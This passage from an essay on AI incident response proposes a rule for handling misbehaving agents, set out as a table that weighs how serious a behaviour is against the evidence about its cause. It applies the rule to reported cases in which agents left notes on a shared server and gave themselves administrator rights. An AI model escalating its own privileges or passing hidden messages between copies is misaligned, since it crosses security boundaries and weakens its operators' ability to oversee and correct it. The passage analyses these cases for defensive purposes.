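Responders could also make the opposite mistake of treating every fault as a learned disposition, which would waste models and time. The effort involved is substantial. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, before its July incidents came to light, and its month-long freeze held up every change to its training environments. If it had discarded a model for each flawed environment it found, it could not have trained any model. Many faults also have nothing to do with training. A wrong entry in an agent's memory can make it repeat a mistake indefinitely, and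 deleting the entry fixes the problem completely.

The response can depend on how serious the behavior is and how strong the evidence is that the agent's policy will produce it again. A behavior is serious if the agent tried to cross a security boundary, act against outsiders or interfere with oversight. Failed attempts should count too, because a harmful command shows the same tendency whether or not it succeeds.

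| Evidence about the cause | Minor behavior | Serious behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leftovers explain it, and enough replays from a clean start do not repeat it | Clean up and resume | Clean up, then restart in stages under monitoring |
| Nobody has tested the cause | Clean up, keep working and run some replays | Stop the affected copies and lock the weights until replays are complete |
| It has returned from a clean start | Mask it now and correct the rewards before the next training run | Quarantine the model and its derivatives, then roll back, retrain or retire them |

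Under this rule, the first note on May 12 would have required very little response. An agent had asked for a missing file through a server it had permission to write to. Someone could have cleared the note, fixed the task and run a few hundred copies, starting with an empty server, to see whether any left another note.

By June 27, agents had given themselves administrator rights, which counts as serious. Nobody had tested the cause, so the rule would have required stopping the affected copies and locking the weights that day. OpenAI locked the weights almost four weeks later, by July 23. After the new board appeared on July 8, the rule would also have required extending the quarantine to the derived models and changing the policy before any restart.

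The rule is easier to apply in hindsight, and it would sometimes take a model out of service when the only problem was a bad note. A developer who prepares replay environments in advance can return a wrongly suspected model to service in days instead of months.
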